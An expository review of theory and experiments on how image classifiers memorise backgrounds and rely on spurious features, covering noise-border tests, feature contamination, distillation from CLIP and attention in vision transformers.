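To test for memorisation, an experimenter shows the trained network only the background of a training picture and checks whether the network returns that picture's label. With real photographs, the network might answer correctly just because it has learned a common pairing, such as ducks and water. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, rule this out by using random noise as the background. They surround each picture with a border of noise, train on the bordered pictures, and then set everything inside the border to zero. The spurious accuracy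 is the share of these blanked pictures that the network labels correctly (they call the noise "spurious" although it is unrelated to the label). A model that has not memorised the borders should score no better than chance.

### How one picture changes the model

The theory splits a picture z into a core part x, which determines the label g, and an independent noise part y. The model is f(z) = φ(z)·θ, where φ is a fixed function that turns the picture into a long list of features. Training changes only the weights θ. There are more weights than training pictures, so the model can fit every label exactly, and gradient descent on the squared error finds the exact fit whose weights are closest to their starting values.

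Compare this model with one trained on the same pictures except the first, and call the second model f₋₁. The stability with respect to picture 1 is the difference between their outputs, S(z) = f(z) − f₋₁(z). On picture 1 itself, f outputs the label exactly, so

S(z₁) = g₁ − f₋₁(z₁).

This is the error f₋₁ makes on a picture outside its training set, so averaging the squared error over pictures gives the generalisation error R.

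Both models fit all the other training pictures, so the difference between their weights can't affect the outputs on those pictures. It has to point along u, the part of φ(z₁) at right angles to the other pictures' features. For any input z, this gives

S(z) = F(z, z₁)·S(z₁), where F(z, z₁) = φ(z)·u / ‖u‖².

F is the feature alignment between z and picture 1. It is 1 for picture 1 itself and 0 for an input whose features have no component along u. Now let zˢ have the background of picture 1 but an unrelated object. Bombari and Mondelli prove that for two kinds of model, F(zˢ, z₁) is close to a positive constant γ, the same for every picture. The output on the background is then

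f(zˢ) = f₋₁(zˢ) + γ(g₁ − f₋₁(z₁)).

Suppose cats have the label +1 and ships −1, and γ is 0.3. A model trained without a certain cat picture outputs 0.4 on the whole picture and −0.1 on its border. Adding the picture to the training set raises the border's output by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, to 0.08, so the model now classifies the border alone as "cat". If the model had already output 0.9 on the whole picture, the border's output would rise by only 0.03, and the model would still classify the border as "ship".

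### The bound

The term f₋₁(zˢ) doesn't depend on the label of picture 1, because neither the model nor the input contains that picture's object. The covariance between label and output therefore comes entirely from the other term:

Cov(f(zˢ), g₁) = γ·Cov(S(z₁), g₁) ≤ γ·√R·√Var(g₁).

The inequality holds because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S(z₁) is at most √R.

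Let the two labels be equally common, so that Var(g₁) = 1, and keep γ at 0.3. If the model's output on unseen pictures is s times the true label plus independent noise with variance v, then R = (1 − s)² + v and the covariance is γ(1 − s).

| s | v | Generalisation error R | Covariance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
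| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 |

Better generalisation thus forces memorisation down, but generalisation error can also occur without any memorisation, as the bottom row shows. The covariance also doesn't determine the spurious accuracy. For example, if the outputs on all borders would otherwise lie within 0.01 of zero, a shift of 0.05 towards the right label makes every answer correct.

A model with low generalisation error can still have stored a lot about its training set. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that all models that exactly fit noisy labels store the same amount of information about the noise. The models differ in how much of that information affects their predictions on new inputs. In one example with 16 irrelevant inputs, five such models had error rates between 0.1 and 13.1 percentage points above the best achievable.

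### The share of background and the activation function

The constant γ depends on the features. In a random features model, the first layer of a two-layer network keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the output weights. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, where the weights barely change, the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. With one hidden layer, each unit contributes z·σ′(w·z), which is the whole image z multiplied by the slope of the activation function σ.

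Let α be the share of the input that is background. For the NTK model, the theorem gives

γ = α · Σ m_l² α^l / Σ m_l², with both sums over l = 1, 2, 3, ...

Here m_l is the size of the degree-l part of σ′ when σ′ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial per degree. Two pictures with the same background but different objects have an overlap of about α. The degree-l part turns this overlap into α^l, and the factor z contributes one more α. The table gives γ when σ′ is a constant plus one other Hermite polynomial.

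| Share of background α | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

High-degree activation functions respond very differently to inputs that are only partly alike, so the background alone produces only a small part of the response to the full image. The NTK theorem excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Applying the formula to ReLU anyway gives γ of about 0.17 at α = 0.5.

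For random features, Bombari and Mondelli prove only that γ is at most 1 and has a positive lower bound that increases with α. In both models, any background that makes up a fixed share of the input leads to positive alignment if the activation function is non-linear.

### Borders of noise on digits and photographs

Bombari and Mondelli tested these predictions on synthetic data, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise borders 10 pixels wide to the digits and 8 pixels wide to the photographs, so noise filled about two-thirds of each bordered digit and just over half of each bordered photograph. Besides the two models in the theory, they trained fully connected networks, a small CNN and two ResNets. The proofs don't cover these networks, which learn their own features. Chance accuracy on the ten-class image tasks was 10%.

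With more training pictures, test accuracy rose and spurious accuracy fell. This agrees with the theory, but extra pictures could also reduce memorisation in other ways. On the synthetic data, which give a cleaner test of alignment, a larger share of noise or an activation function with stronger low-degree parts raised spurious accuracy without changing test accuracy. With the NTK model, high-degree activation functions also reduced memorisation on MNIST (ones against sevens) and CIFAR-10 (cats against ships).

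### Unusual pictures

The bound averages over all pictures, so a model with low generalisation error can still strongly memorise a few backgrounds, most clearly those of mislabelled pictures. If a picture has the label +1 but the model would otherwise output −0.9, then S(z₁) is 1.9, and with γ = 0.3 the output on its background rises by 0.57.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one class. When the pattern was made of random pixels, one to three such pictures out of 50,000 or more were enough for networks to associate it with the class. They measured this by adding the pattern to test pictures and counting how often it raised the predicted probability of the class by more than 0.1. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST across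 all the networks.

They found a similar effect with natural scenery. They removed every training picture with a certain setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures made a pretrained ResNet-50 significantly more likely to give that object's label to other objects in the same setting. This is a rare correlation rather than the memorisation of one picture, but it shows that a few pictures can change how a model classifies new ones. Yang and colleagues also cite a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

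### Memorised backgrounds in real photographs

For real photographs, the background test needs a second network to show how well ordinary correlations predict the label. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet. They took a crop containing only background from a photograph in the first network's training set. With each network, they then found the pictures in a third part of ImageNet that had the most similar activations, and used the labels of those pictures to predict the missing object. If only the first network's activations gave the right label, the likely reason was memorisation.

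They mainly studied VICReg, a label-free method that trains a network to give similar activations to different crops of the same photograph. After 1,000 passes through the training set, the label could be recovered from the first network but not the second for over 15% of photographs, and from the second but not the first for under 5%. They treat the second figure as chance and conclude that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training set. In one example, a crop of plain water matched pictures of dams with the first network, but pictures of sea turtles and submarines with the second.

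An ordinary classifier memorised much less than VICReg. Among the 20% of photographs with the most confident predictions, the first network's advantage was about 9 points for the classifier and over 30 for VICReg.

VICReg's advantage stayed roughly constant as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs, although the gap between a linear probe's training and test accuracy fell by more than half. Bombari and Mondelli's theory covers models that fit labels, which may explain why this appears to conflict with their result. VICReg's training directly rewards linking a background to the rest of its own photograph, and a linear probe's accuracy doesn't measure how well VICReg does that on new photographs. *Measuring Dejavu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan et al., 2024) found that published open-source models typically memorise less than similar models trained on a subset of the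 data, which is closer to the theory's prediction.

### Why accurate networks still use backgrounds

Bombari and Mondelli's bound applies to backgrounds that are independent of the label. When backgrounds predict the label, using them can lower the generalisation error, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. A network can therefore memorise few individual backgrounds and still rely on water to recognise boats.

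Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse background use in linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared weights. In their setup, the label depends only on the object, but the background is correlated with the object. They measure background use as the covariance between an image's label and the model's output after an unrelated object replaces the original one.

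A model with two inputs, the object and the background, illustrates the effect of the penalty. Each input is +1 or −1, and their correlation is 0.8. The label equals the object, and we assume unlimited data.

| Penalty λ | Weight on object | Weight on background | Background use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

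A moderate penalty favours spreading the weight over both inputs, because two smaller weights have a lower sum of squares than one large weight. A very large penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

Real training sets are limited, so some penalty usually reduces the test error. With unlimited data and no label noise, the best penalty would be zero. Bombari and Mondelli assume that there is enough data for the number of inputs and that the object inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They prove that the penalty that minimises test error then lies in the range where background use is positive and increases with the penalty, so the most accurate model of this kind uses the background.

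They also prove that a random features model with far more units than training pictures behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, even if the experimenter sets none. The size of this penalty depends on the size of the activation function's non-linear part relative to its linear part, but not on the degree of the non-linear part. Replacing a low-degree non-linear part with a high-degree one of the same size can thus reduce the memorisation of individual backgrounds without reducing the use of predictive ones.

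Memorisation can also make a network rely more on a predictive background. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study a linear classifier of cows and camels in which grass or sand usually matches the animal and each picture also has its own noise. Without the noise, the classifier has to use the animal to fit the few pictures whose background doesn't match. With enough noise, and a background signal on a much larger scale than the animal's, it can fit those pictures by memorising their noise instead. They prove that its answers on new pictures then follow the background, although its training accuracy is perfect with or without the noise.

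*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) simulated almost the same setup with 1,000 training examples. Ordinary logistic regression did worse on the minority groups as the number of noise inputs grew. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise inputs than examples. The core feature was therefore available to ordinary logistic regression too, and a major reason it failed was that the spurious feature had a larger scale.

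## Whether the theories hold in large networks

The theorems about background features concern small networks and artificial images. The table compares the theorems' assumptions with how Zhang and colleagues, who proposed feature contamination, trained two large networks on ImageNet.

| | Layers | Weights that training changes | Training pictures | Pictures per step | Change at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
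| LaBonte and Muthukumar | 2 | all | inputs of ±1, one core and one spurious feature | many more than the number of inputs, always new | the spurious feature reverses |
| Zhang and colleagues (theory) | 2 | first layer | independent features at right angles | a very large batch, always new | all background features reverse |
| Bombari and Mondelli | 2 | weights on fixed features | object plus independent noise | the whole training set | the object disappears |
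| *On the Role of Label Noise* | 2 (CNN) | first layer | one object patch and one noise patch | the whole training set | noise from training pictures reappears |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 50 | all | 1.3 million photographs, about 100 times each | 256 | sketches, new settings and others |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 12 blocks | all | the same, about 200 times each | 256 | the same |

A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values, so LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem would need batches much larger than that. Batches of 256 give far noisier updates, and the theorem doesn't establish how this noise affects a weak core feature. In a deep network, earlier layers also transform what later layers receive, so features that are orthogonal in the input may overlap by layer 30.

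In practice, networks also see the same photographs more than once during training, so one network can memorise backgrounds, rely on spurious features and be affected by contamination at the same time, a combination that none of these theorems covers.

### Students that copy CLIP

Many methods for making classifiers robust add a training objective that should produce better activations. When such a method fails, the objective may be wrong, or training on a good objective may still not produce a robust network. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out the first explanation by giving networks good activations to copy.

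They took a pretrained network (the teacher) and a randomly initialised network with the same architecture (the student). They distilled the teacher into the student by training the student to minimise the squared distance between the two networks' final activations. Then they trained a linear probe on each network's frozen activations and tested both probes on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

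Five of the six teachers were CLIP models, and the sixth was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The eight test sets were five variants of ImageNet, wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and sketches (DomainNet). All figures below are accuracies except those for iWildCam, which are F1 scores.

| Teacher | Data | Teacher, familiar | Student, familiar | Teacher, unfamiliar | Student, unfamiliar |
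|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.4 | 41.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16 | ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | iWildCam | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Camelyon17 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
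| CLIP ResNet-50 | DomainNet | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

The students were more robust than ordinary networks of similar accuracy, but on the ImageNet variants they closed only about half of the average gap between ordinary networks and the teachers.

Zhang and colleagues write that the copying succeeded, because students matched their teachers on familiar data. They did so on Camelyon17 and, for the four CLIP ResNets, on ImageNet. In the other three rows, the student was 6 to 17 points worse than its teacher on familiar pictures, so poor copying may explain part of its failure on unfamiliar ones.

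Where the copying did succeed, feature contamination could explain the gap. In the simulations, a ReLU network learned background features even when it was trained only to output the core features. A simpler explanation is that the student was trained only on ImageNet photographs, and two networks can give the same outputs on every photograph but different outputs on sketches.

CLIP, by contrast, learned from a huge and varied collection of pictures. Zhang and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who removed pictures resembling the test sets from CLIP's training data and found that much of its robustness remained. This is good evidence that near-copies of test pictures are not the main cause of CLIP's robustness. The comparison between CLIP and the student is still unequal, because the remaining data were presumably much more varied than ImageNet.

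Zhang and colleagues also argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because any such correlations in the teacher's activations should affect both networks similarly. This doesn't seem to follow, because the student can learn a spurious feature that its teacher doesn't have. Suppose one of the teacher's activations measures how cow-like the animal is and ignores grass. In ImageNet, that activation will usually be high when there is grass, so the student can learn to use grass to predict it.

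The gap also depends on the kind of change. For the CLIP ResNet-50, the gap was 13 points on artistic renditions and 11 on sketches, but only 5 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about drawing style than about backgrounds.

### Uneven firing in deep networks

In the theory of feature contamination, training makes each unit active mostly on one class. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 by comparing trained and randomly initialised versions of each. For every block, they computed how often the units were active on each ImageNet class. After training, the rates were close to zero for most classes and high for a few.

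The later ResNet blocks and all the transformer blocks had uneven firing rates even with random weights. Only the earlier ResNet blocks became uneven through training. Contamination requires uneven firing, whatever its cause, so these results support that part of the theory. They don't support its explanation of the unevenness, at least in the transformer.

The rates are also averages over all the units in a block, while the theory concerns single units. If each of 1,000 units fired for a different one of 1,000 classes, every class would have the same average rate, and the asymmetry would not show up in the averages.

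A second measure avoids this problem. The selectivity of a unit is

(μ_max − μ) / (|μ_max| + |μ| + ε),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most, μ is its average over all classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit with averages of 2 and 0.5 has a selectivity of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Distilled networks had higher selectivity than random ones, and their selectivity fell on unfamiliar pictures.

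Contamination predicts both results, but so does almost any theory of classification. A network can tell classes apart only if its units respond differently to them, and those differences should shrink on pictures that are harder for the network to classify. A unit that responded only to cows, whatever the background, would have very high selectivity without any contamination.

### Style changes and red borders

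Zhang and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps for a CLIP ResNet-50 and its student. The student's maps gave most weight to the object on familiar pictures, but less on unfamiliar ones. The object's weight also fell when they used style transfer to change the look of a picture by controlled amounts.

This fits the theory, in which a changed background can lower a unit's input until the unit no longer passes on information about the object. But the maps would also fade if the network had failed to recognise the object, and style transfer makes that likely because it repaints the object too and may turn a cow's fur into brush strokes. Zhang and colleagues treat the core features as intact, which is doubtful for a network that recognises animals partly by texture. Pasting an unaltered cow onto new scenery would be a better test.

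Zhang and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 comes closer to the theory. They added a border of brick-red pixels to the training photographs, shrank the results to the original size and trained a ResNet-32 on them. The border was unrelated to the label. They then visualised the filters in the network's 31st layer and compared them with those of a ResNet-32 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The colours in the two sets of visualisations differed clearly. The red areas had no obvious shape, which the researchers attribute to random cropping and flipping during training.

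The contamination theory predicts that red will enter the filters, while theories based on spurious correlation do not predict this. However, Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training before making the visualisations. Moayeri and colleagues found that this kind of training increases ResNets' relative sensitivity to the background, so a ResNet-32 trained without it might have less red in its filters.

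Red in a filter could also serve a harmless purpose, such as locating the edge of the photograph or cancelling the border's effect. Changing the border to blue at test time would show whether the network's predictions depend on the red border, but the experiment included only visualisations.

### The linearisation conjecture

CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures better, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is because diverse pretraining keeps background features but makes them linear. A linear feature adds its own direction to the activations without interfering with other features.

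The earlier example of a cow unit and a camel unit shows why this would help. With a background strength of −0.7, both units output zero for a cow of strength 0.5 and also for a camel, so no last layer could distinguish the animals. If the network instead stored the two features separately, as (0.5, −0.7) for the cow and (−0.5, −0.7) for the camel, a last layer that gave the second number zero weight would classify both animals correctly on any background.

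The main evidence comes from PACS, a dataset of seven classes shown in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the kind of picture from a network's activations. The error was 0.06% for a CLIP ViT-B/16, 0.19% for a CLIP ResNet-50 and 1.02% for a ResNet-50 trained on all the kinds except sketches. The networks correctly named the object in 91.6%, 85.7% and 76.5% of the sketches, respectively.

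The order agrees with the conjecture, but a linear classifier can identify a picture's style with 99% accuracy even from the ordinary network's features. Such a small difference between networks can hardly explain a gap of 9 to 15 points on sketches. Being able to identify style easily also doesn't show that style has no effect along the directions that encode the object. And style may have been relevant to CLIP's training task, since captions often mention that something is a sketch or a painting.

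They also found that more units were active in the first residual block of the CLIP ResNet-50 than in its student's, although the two models had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. They reason that separate features should activate separate units. This is weak evidence, because units in the first block respond only to small patterns such as edges and colours, and differences in training could also change how many are active.

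Kirichenko and colleagues found that Waterbirds scores are roughly the sum of a bird score and a scene score, which may be more relevant. We would expect additive scores from linear features, and the networks they studied had been pretrained on ImageNet. If the conjecture is right, the sum should fit worse for a network trained from random weights, which would be easy to check on a larger dataset.

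### When attention selects the object

The theorems in the opening table don't cover attention, which might let a transformer ignore background patches. Three papers each analyse a transformer with one attention layer: *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022), *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), and *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

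| | Attention depends on | Background patches contain | Starting weights | Proved result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | position only | the object's feature with random signs, or only noise | random | attention groups positions that belong together |
| Li and colleagues | patch content | patterns unrelated to the label | already separate the patterns | attention moves to patches that decide the label |
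| Jiang and colleagues | patch content | random noise | random | low test loss if the object is strong enough or the pictures numerous enough |

In the model of Jelassi and colleagues, attention learns which positions to add together. These are the same for every picture, so a non-linear function has to pick out the object afterwards. Suppose a picture has four groups of four patches. The object's group contains four +1s, and each of the other three contains two −1s and two zeros. Adding all the patches gives 4 − 6 = −2, which has the wrong sign. Adding within each group, cubing the sums and then adding the cubes gives 64 − 8 − 8 − 8 = 40, which has the right sign.

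The transformer learns the groups only when the data has the right structure. When Jelassi and colleagues used purely random patches and labels computed by a small CNN, it classified well without learning the groups. A small ViT with attention based only on position reached 68.9% on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version, so this restriction is more realistic than it sounds.

Only Li and colleagues prove that attention selects the patches that determine the label. In their model, each patch is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. The label depends on which of two patterns, say cow and camel, appears in more patches, and the other patterns are irrelevant. During training, the share of attention on patches with the more common of the two approaches 1. The number of training pictures that guarantees perfect classification grows as 1/α², where α is the average share of patches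 with that pattern. If training leaves the attention weights fixed, the number grows as 1/α⁴. Halving the object's share of the picture therefore multiplies this number by 4 when attention is trained and by 16 when it is fixed.

The proof assumes that the starting weights already map the patterns to nearly perpendicular vectors, a condition closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. It also keeps the output layer fixed. Most importantly, it assumes that the background is unrelated to the label, so the theorem gives no reason to expect attention to ignore grass that usually appears with cows.

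Li and colleagues trained a five-block ViT on images in which 90% of the birds but only 10% of the airplanes appeared on photographs of plants, and the rest had blank backgrounds. Test accuracy rose as they removed more of the background patches by hand. The attention learned in training had therefore not made the plants harmless, although removing them also weakened the correlation between background and class in the training set.

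In Li and colleagues' proof, training barely strengthens the irrelevant patterns even though the network contains ReLU units, which seems to conflict with feature contamination. This may be because attention filters out most of the background before it reaches those units. Their guarantee also covers only new pictures from the training distribution, whereas contamination causes errors when the background changes.

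Jiang and colleagues study memorisation in a transformer trained on pictures with one object patch and several patches of noise. The transformer does well on new pictures only if N·SNR² is large enough. Here N is the number of training pictures and SNR is the strength of the object relative to the noise, so an object half as strong requires four times as many pictures. If the product is too small, the transformer still fits its training set, but it does so by using the noise.

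If the value weights respond more to the object than to the noise, the gradient increases attention to the object, which in turn strengthens the value weights' response to it. The same feedback loop can favour noise instead. But the proof requires the vector for each patch to have far more than N² entries, where N is the number of training images. For ImageNet, N² is about 1.7 trillion, while ViT-B/16 uses 768 numbers per patch.

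### Predictions that large networks could refute

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations and Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks represent core and spurious features in separate units. If this held in large networks, disconnecting the spurious units should correct most of the errors they cause. Le and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18, and it barely helped. They also found no clear set of spurious units in a vision transformer. These networks therefore don't seem to separate the features strictly, unless the attribution maps Le and colleagues used led them to the wrong units.

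The XOR theory also predicts that, early in training, the spurious weight grows at a rate proportional to ½ − λ, where λ is the share of minority examples. Raising λ from 5% to 25% lowers ½ − λ from 0.45 to 0.25, so it should reduce the growth rate by almost half. Le and colleagues varied λ over this range on Waterbirds but compared only fully trained networks. Repeating their experiment while recording the score for the background alone during training would test the prediction.

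Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes experiments partly test the theory's prediction for very small λ. Their networks, trained from random weights, still encoded the harder half of the picture when only 1% of examples were exceptions. This suggests that the near-total failure the theorem predicts on minority examples need not last in practice. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a limited number of training steps.

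The learning rate is a clearer problem. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that it is very small, and in their idealised model a higher rate only speeds up the same process. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher rates changed how much fully trained networks relied on the spurious feature, so a theory that assumes a very small rate leaves out an important effect.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* predicts that a CNN first learns the object and later memorises the noise in wrongly labelled pictures. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the final error is at least 5% on test pictures that reuse noise from the training set. An experimenter could check for this order in a large network by saving copies of it throughout training and testing each copy on the backgrounds of mislabelled pictures.

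The linear-network exception is hard to test directly because a deep network without non-linear functions is a linear classifier and would do badly on photographs. One could instead freeze a pretrained network and train two classifiers on its activations, one linear and one with a layer of ReLU units, using images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label. If contamination arises as Zhang and colleagues describe, the ReLU classifier should lose more accuracy on new backgrounds than the linear one. They have compared linear and ReLU networks only in simulations.

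Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with evenly mixed scenery, and it did slightly better on plain grey backgrounds than with scenery. Contamination should have weakened the units' responses, because grey removes scenery that was present throughout training. Any such effect was too small to outweigh the benefit of having no clutter around the bird. However, the theorem concerns backgrounds that reverse rather than ones replaced with grey, and the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Scenery that is new to the network but as cluttered as the original would be a harder test.
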